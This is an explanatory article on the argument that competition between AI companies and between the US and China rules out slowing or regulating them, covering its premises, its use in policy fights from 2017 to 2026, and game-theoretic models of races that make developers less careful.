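# Competition Between AI Companies as an Argument Against Slowing or Regulating Them

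## What is the argument from competition?

The argument from competition is a common reason given for not slowing or regulating the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, the argument is that if one company holds back, a competitor will take its place and the world will be no safer. The competitor may be another company in the same country or a foreign one, usually Chinese. Companies, investors and governments have all used the argument. It often comes with two related claims: that the leading AI companies have become too important to restrain, and that the technology has spread too far for anyone to restrain it.

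In 2026, some leaders of AI companies began to call for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, said he agreed. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a petition on the subject that mentioned "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no company could realistically slow down alone. Many supporters of a slowdown therefore agree with its opponents that competition limits what one company can do, but disagree with them about what follows from that.

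### Frontier developers and the race between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best available at the time. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The essayist Alberto wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated progress and that the others would struggle to catch up (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Google has since released four Gemini 4 models and claims that the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The best-known Chinese challenger in this year's debate is Moonshot, which published the weights of its Kimi K3 model (the numbers needed to run it), so anyone with enough hardware can use it.

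Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lawmakers needed a cruder marker than capability, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

Racing dynamics are the effect of rivals' progress, or fear of it, on how fast and how carefully a developer works. In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safeguards in response to the others for fear of losing ground. A race to the top happens when talent, customers or the public reward safeguards, so competitors respond to one another by raising them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to start a race to the top. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies that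 lost out, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for a company at the front, and that such a company speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this trade-off is a bad one if the "top" is still far from safe, since rivals copy the speed along with the safeguards.

### What restraint can mean

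"Slowing down" covers several measures that would delay a developer by very different amounts of time, but people on both sides talk about it as if it were one thing.

A pause temporarily stops developers from improving frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, includes the option of the government ordering companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Companies would still earn revenue but would stop frontier training. A ban goes further because it has no end date. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

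Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, and he stresses that it does not mean halting training. The AI Futures Project uses the word more loosely to mean any control over when developers reach a given level of capability, including a temporary pause, so two people who both support "pacing" may want different things. The employees' July petition was weaker than either. Its signatories asked for the tools to steer the pace and did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

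Much of the argument about pacing concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law against using a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.

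A safety rule requires precautions but need not limit how fast companies develop AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a typical list: developers test their models and publish a summary of the results and a framework for judging catastrophic risks. California and New York already require this much. Anthropic would add regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. A stricter form uses embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company so that they can check its safety practices. Such rules delay a developer for as long as compliance takes, and longer if a regulator can block a model that fails.

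A delayed release only changes when outsiders get a finished model. The company can still use the model itself and train the next one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and limit access by tier because officials had found abilities in the model like those that led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic. In November 2026, Anthropic was delaying the general release of new frontier models until it could flag misuse better. It had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which is pacing by one company.

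### The premises

Call the developer under discussion A and its competitor B. The full argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint would slow A.
2. B would not slow.
3. B would then take the lead.
4. B's lead would be worse than the risk that restraint avoids.
5. So nobody should restrain A.

The argument works only if every premise is true. If A leads B by six months and a rule delays A by two, premises 1 and 2 are true but premise 3 is false, because A is still four months ahead. People who make the argument often skip premise 3 and go straight from "it would slow us" to "they would win".

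Premise 4 is a comparison, and writing it out shows how much it contains. Let *p* be the chance that restraint hands B the lead, *L* the harm that B's lead would do, *r* the amount by which restraint cuts the chance of an AI disaster, and *D* the harm of that disaster. The argument goes through only if

*p* × *L* > *r* × *D*

The first three premises together determine *p*. In an example whose numbers it says are uncertain, the AI Futures Project supposes that careful regulation cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. That makes *r* 0.35, so *p* × *L* would have to exceed about a third of *D* for the argument to succeed. The threshold is much lower for someone who thinks regulation would barely reduce the risk.

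If B took the lead, A could lose customers, which would matter to its shareholders. But the public would be harmed only if B were more dangerous than A, or if the competition made everyone more careless.

### Four versions

In the rival-company version, A and B are two firms under the same government. Axios calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would do better if both held back. A company that slows down alone loses sales and perhaps staff, while its rivals keep advancing the technology.

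The rival-country version of the argument is about competition between nations rather than firms. Amodei relies on it when he calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. People have also used it in disputes well beyond the pace of AI. By 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had found it in American fights over antitrust and privacy law.

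The claim that a company is too important to restrain has a different structure, because it doesn't involve B. Its premises are that restraint would damage A and that the economy or national security depends on A, and its conclusion is that the government should leave A alone. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI story. The AI Now Institute describes the national security version, in which AI companies are treated as "strategic national assets". The vocabulary comes largely from bank bailouts, where "too big to fail" described firms whose collapse would do so much damage that people expected the state to rescue them.

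Finally, some say it is too late to restrain anyone because the models, methods and skills are already in too many hands. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* states, "Knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented." Here B is everybody else, and the claim is that restraint would be futile, rather than that it would let B take the lead.

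### What each version supports

Restraint can work at three levels. Unilateral restraint means that one company or country slows down or adds safeguards while its rivals do not. A common rule binds all the relevant competitors, and within one country it is usually a national law. An international agreement extends a common rule to competitors under other governments. The table shows which levels of restraint each version of the argument would count against if its premises were true.

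| Version | One company holds back alone | A law binds every company in the country | An agreement binds the rival country too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company will do it | Counts against | Does not: the law slows the rival as well | Does not |
| A rival country will do it | Counts against, if the company carries its country's lead | Counts against | Does not, if the rival country complies |
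| The company is too important to restrain | Counts against measures that could ruin the company | Same | Same |
| It is too late to restrain anyone | Counts against, for capabilities that have already spread | Same | Same |

The top row matters most in everyday politics, because a company can sincerely say that it cannot slow down alone and then oppose a law that would slow its rivals too. Being unable to slow down alone doesn't justify opposing that law. If anything, it is a reason to want the law, and the July petitioners drew a similar conclusion when they asked the government for help.

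A national law doesn't bind a foreign B, so premise 2 still holds when the rival is in another country. Under an international agreement, premise 2 no longer holds, provided that B complies. Doubts about whether B would cheat restore the premise, and are a reason to ask how the parties would check each other. According to DigiconAsia, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in June that a meaningful pause needs several major labs in different countries to act under common rules, and that agreeing on those rules would be extremely difficult.

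Amodei accepts the argument at one level and rejects it at another. In his September plan, Anthropic takes the first step, embedded evaluators, alone. The second step needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs the cooperation of other governments, including China's. He makes the same distinction on self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

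*Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper on what developers should do when a model fails a safety test, describes four schemes: a voluntary pause under public pressure, a collective agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind all of them, and a legal duty. The second and third are intermediate options that set common rules without a statute.

The arguments in the last two rows of the table work differently. A law that treats all companies alike doesn't answer the claim that the companies are too important to restrain, since it would lower all their share prices together. But that claim applies only to measures harsh enough to threaten a company, and a duty to publish test results is not that harsh. The too-late version applies at every level, but only to what has already spread. Governments may still be able to affect models that nobody has built yet.

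### Which premises are matters of fact

The first three premises are empirical.

The useful evidence for premise 1 is how much delay a given measure causes. This includes training and release dates before and after a law takes effect, and the staff and computing power that compliance uses. Whether the measure slows development or speeds it up also needs checking. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, notes that American car safety rules pushed manufacturers, often against stiff opposition, towards airbags and antilock brakes.

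Premise 2 depends on whether B wants to keep going and whether it can. Evidence of what B wants includes what it does when A slows and whether it is trying to win at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger talk of a US–China race comes almost entirely from the West. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that a race was under way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

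Whether B can keep going depends on how much it borrows from A. Fast-following means keeping close to a leader by using its outputs, published ideas, proven methods or cheaper second-hand inputs. One form is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive proposes measuring what share of each new non-American model derives from the public capabilities of American ones, but nobody has a firm figure. The AI Futures Project estimates a raw American lead of 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted. Together, these guesses imply that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two thirds of its present speed.

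Premise 3 requires a measure of the lead, but "lead" is vague. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. The lead also depends on security. If a rival state can steal a model soon after its developer trains it, racing ahead adds little to the lead, and time spent securing the models might add more.

Premise 4 is only partly empirical, but surveys can help with the risk side. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, with a chance to revise after seeing their peers' reasons. Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, at an average of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities.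 They gave a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues note that these estimates are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The estimates also concern the danger of racing, so the harm of B's lead needs separate evidence, above all on how a small advantage in models would turn into military or political dominance.

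The other two versions also rest on factual premises. Whether a company is too important to restrain depends on what relies on it, how quickly others could replace it, and how much restraint it could survive. The claim that it is too late for restraint depends on which dangerous capabilities have already spread, and on what the next ones still require that only a few companies or states have.

The rest of premise 4 is a value judgement. Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a rival's dominance is worse than a given chance of losing control of AI altogether. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some might accept a double-digit chance of that loss if they found falling behind intolerable.

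## Who has used the argument, and for which policies?

The competition argument was common in Washington well before ChatGPT. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Since then, companies and officials have cited the rivalry to argue against privacy rules, corporate break-ups and safety tests, and for military contracts, chip controls and, more recently, some kinds of regulation.

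### Privacy rules and break-ups

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), appeared before the US Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. A press photographer captured his notes, which included an answer in case anyone raised the idea of breaking up the company. The AI Now Institute quotes it: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

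In 2021, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, made the same argument against several antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. It claimed that the bills threatened national security and complained, among other things, that new limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then sent a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that had links to, or received money from, the large technology companies.

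The AI Now Institute points out that the Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and passing data-protection laws, although such laws don't guarantee enforcement. Both campaigns were therefore at least partly wrong to assume that China would leave its own companies alone.

### Military spending and chip controls

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece, criticizes the commission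 for seeing failure to be first as the main risk of AI.

Companies that sold to the military made a similar argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Here the rivalry is a reason to restrain B, whereas Zuckerberg used it as a reason to leave A alone. Chip controls are meant to make the second premise false, because a rival without enough chips has to slow down. Someone can therefore support both the controls and safety rules at home, as Amodei does.

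After ChatGPT was released, some of Biden's officials came to believe that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

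### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill treated American developers alike, so only the version of the argument about rival countries could count against it.

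It is hard to say how much the argument mattered in the debate over SB 1047. According to Responsible Statecraft, the bill's opponents also widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation. It also reports that the appeal to national security seems to work best in Washington. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has described politicians there who favour regulation until he brings up China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

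### What the companies asked for in March 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The administration then invited proposals for an AI Action Plan.

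*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares what the largest companies asked for. It covers Biden's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different limits on how many American AI chips they could import.

| Company | AI laws | Chip exports | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A narrow, voluntary federal framework that overrides state laws | More countries in the tier without limits | A global ban on Huawei chips and on some Chinese models; resistance to foreign copyright rules |
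| Google | One national framework that overrides state laws; federal rules for particular uses, but no liability for developers when others misuse their tools | Opposed the diffusion rule as too heavy a burden on American cloud companies | A privacy exemption for publicly available information |
| Anthropic | A strong role for federal bodies in security evaluations | Tighter limits on second-tier countries; no sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |

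Microsoft, like OpenAI, wanted more countries in the top tier, but it also wanted more money for enforcement.

OpenAI relied most heavily on the rivalry with China. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI had also changed its mind about legislation, which it had loudly demanded a year or two earlier. It now proposed that companies let the government test their models in return for contracts, warnings about security threats and relief from state laws. The relief was the new part, since most of the leading companies had already agreed to such tests under Biden.

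The companies agreed that America should stay ahead, but Anthropic concluded that chip controls should be tighter, while Google concluded that the existing rule was already too burdensome. You can therefore infer very little about which policy a company wants from its desire to beat China.

### State laws and the European AI Act

Within the United States, the argument was soon used mainly to support preemption, a federal override of state laws. Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan proposed to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI laws.

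After failing in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The order's stated reason was that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, but it made an exception for child protection (Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)).

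Six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, now proposes "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. The bipartisan National Governors Association also wants Congress to preserve state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

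Supporters of preemption tend to combine two complaints. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable, since the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. But it supports a single national rule, which could be strict. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

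The European Union has used competitiveness as a reason to delay part of its AI Act. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. Mario Draghi, who had written a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, called for a pause in September 2025, and the Commission proposed a delay two months later. The delay took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The argument is different in Europe because the fear is of falling further behind American and Chinese competitors that already lead.

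### Chips under Trump

Biden's officials had withheld chips from China so that America would win, but Trump's officials used the same goal to justify selling them. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, so they cared less about keeping China from reaching it first and more about spreading American products. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese buyers.

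Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for those sales. He argues that Chinese companies will come to depend on American chips if they can buy them, and that a ban pushes China to develop its own. Amodei replies that China will build a chip industry either way and that American chips would give it a big boost in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes both positions and notes Nvidia's financial interest, since Huang puts the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

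This is a disagreement about cause and effect, and there is now some evidence on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales. If Beijing did this to avoid depending on American chips, that is a serious problem for Huang's strategy, which only works if China is willing to buy them.

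Restricting China's access to computing power has a drawback too. In November 2026 the Trump administration stopped overseas data centres from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reported that Tencent expected its future models to take longer, which is what supporters of controls want. But analysts also expected the rules to make home-grown chips a priority for Chinese companies that had seen them as a back-up. Amodei could therefore be right about the next few years and Huang about the longer run.

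Huang's position has become more guarded. He resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that raised national security questions, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. While he was gone, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. In December, Huang told the House that national security must set the boundaries for sales, but he still warned against ceding AI infrastructure to China, as he thought the United States had done with 5G phone networks (Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*). Two days later, he wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, "America must win the global AI competition."

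Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened that hearing by saying "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, drew a third conclusion from the same scandal, that America should move faster on AI.

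### The reversal of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers were asking for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared their proposals:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one for American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews and could later make them a condition of entering the market.
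- Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models as leverage.

None of the three had given up on the rivalry with China, since they all wanted the United States to set the terms. Their proposals mainly address the rival-company version of the argument, by binding the companies together.

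Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that keep out smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process. Sacks made the same charge when OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two companies sell access to closed models and so would benefit from stricter scrutiny of open ones (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). But they disagreed over rules in Massachusetts, where Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue violators, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

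Meta's position is less clear. In January 2025, before joining Meta as its chief AI officer, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, he wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable AI, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

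When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, Trump refused to slow down, answering that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold America back in its race with China.

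Yet his administration does restrain AI companies in practice. In the summer it intervened twice to limit or delay access to new models, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, and officials privately told Axios that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. In September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that such commitments can shape what people later expect of a responsible company. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). So at the end of 2026 the White House accepts voluntary controls at home and export controls on China,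 but rejects international rules.

Beijing did not welcome the American calls for a slowdown either. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter chip controls alongside pacing. But China does not reject international rules in principle. Xi Jinping proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in November 2025, and at the Shenzhen talks a year later he called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

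### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics say the argument helps to produce the rivalry it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Suppose A believes its rival B will never slow down. A speeds up and tries to cut off B's supply of chips. B concludes that A wants to dominate it, and speeds up as well. Even if A's belief was false at first, A's reaction has made it true.

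Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes the narrower claim that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage through AGI. A Transformer article, which draws on research its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives evidence against that claim. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This is decent evidence about China's public priorities, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme, and the priorities could change.

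There is less evidence that American rhetoric changes Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, and China's better-documented push for home-grown chips is a response to export controls, which might have existed without the talk of a race.

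In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies a different problem, that the argument has no stopping point. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead over China would make them more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how big it had to be. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" is a reason to postpone regulation indefinitely.

The main reply is that the rivalry is real. China set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions. Chinese models are also serious commercial competitors. Kumari cites data from one measurement company suggesting that some of them can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. None of this shows a race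 to AGI, but an official can worry about losing military or commercial ground without believing there is one. And even if American rhetoric helped start a race, changing the rhetoric now would not necessarily end it.

### What documents can show about motive

Many people who use the argument probably believe it. Transformer's article strongly criticizes the argument but says some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it.

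Public documents show what people asked for, what reasons they gave and sometimes who paid them, but rarely whether they believed those reasons. Zuckerberg's notes come closest, because he did not mean to publish them. They show that he had the China answer ready for a question about breaking up his company, but he could have prepared it whether or not he believed it.

Financial interest doesn't show whether a company believes the argument either. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China, so Huang would have reason to argue for sales whether or not he believed they made China dependent. Better evidence would be a company holding to the argument when it lost money by it, which would suggest sincerity, or internal messages that contradicted the public case, which would suggest cynicism. The nearest thing to such messages so far is a New Yorker report, cited by Transformer, that Altman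 warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One of the officials later decided that the warning was a sales pitch, but that is the official's judgement, not an admission by Altman.

Changes of position are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI asked for legislation, then for a voluntary framework, and then for international certification. Wang went from demanding victory in the "AI War" to warning about losing control of the technology. Either change could be opportunism, but the models became much more capable in the meantime, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

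## Do races make competitors less careful?

Competition between AI companies could endanger the public, whoever wins, by making every company less careful. Most of the research on this is theoretical, because researchers can't observe the same industry without competition. Game theorists have modeled simplified races and worked out what a self-interested developer would do, and a few experimenters have paid volunteers to play similar games. In most of the models, a close race for a large prize makes developers less careful. Results differ on when regulation and better information help, and the experimental evidence is limited.

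### Two games

In the simplest models, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. The tables below use invented payoffs, with A's listed before B's. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by rushing, whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or rushes too (2 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful.

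The second game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. If A expects B to be careful, A should be careful too. A rushes only out of fear that B will rush.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Call A's payoff *a* if both are careful, *b* if only A is, *c* if only B is, and *d* if neither is. A should be careful if

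*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

In the stag hunt above, A does better by being careful whenever *p* is more than two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, A never does better by being careful, even if it is certain that B will be. So reassurance about its rival can be enough to make a company careful in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine for rushing. "We can't slow down because they won't" is a good reason in both games if it is true, but in a stag hunt both companies may rush only because each fears the other will.

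Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discuss what would push a real AI race towards one game or the other. A prisoner's dilemma is more likely if the first company to build a system gains a large advantage, if the front-runners are close together, and if most of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders. It is also more likely if customers can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones, since they then won't pay extra for safety. Sudden leaps in capability would make things worse, because a company that expects to win everything at once has little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

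Liability and regulation encourage care by making carelessness expensive for the company. Repeated competition also encourages it. If companies expect to compete over many releases, each can answer a rival's carelessness with its own, which makes being careless first less attractive and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize them for unsafe products.

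Companies might also have no strong reason to race. Latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that they often do better than pioneers. Askell and colleagues accept this and say they are analyzing more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

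A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. The follower would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking is worth the risk if

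*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore stops at a safety level of Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe. Someone who says that losing the race would be as bad as an AI catastrophe is describing full enmity, the most dangerous case that Armstrong and colleagues consider.

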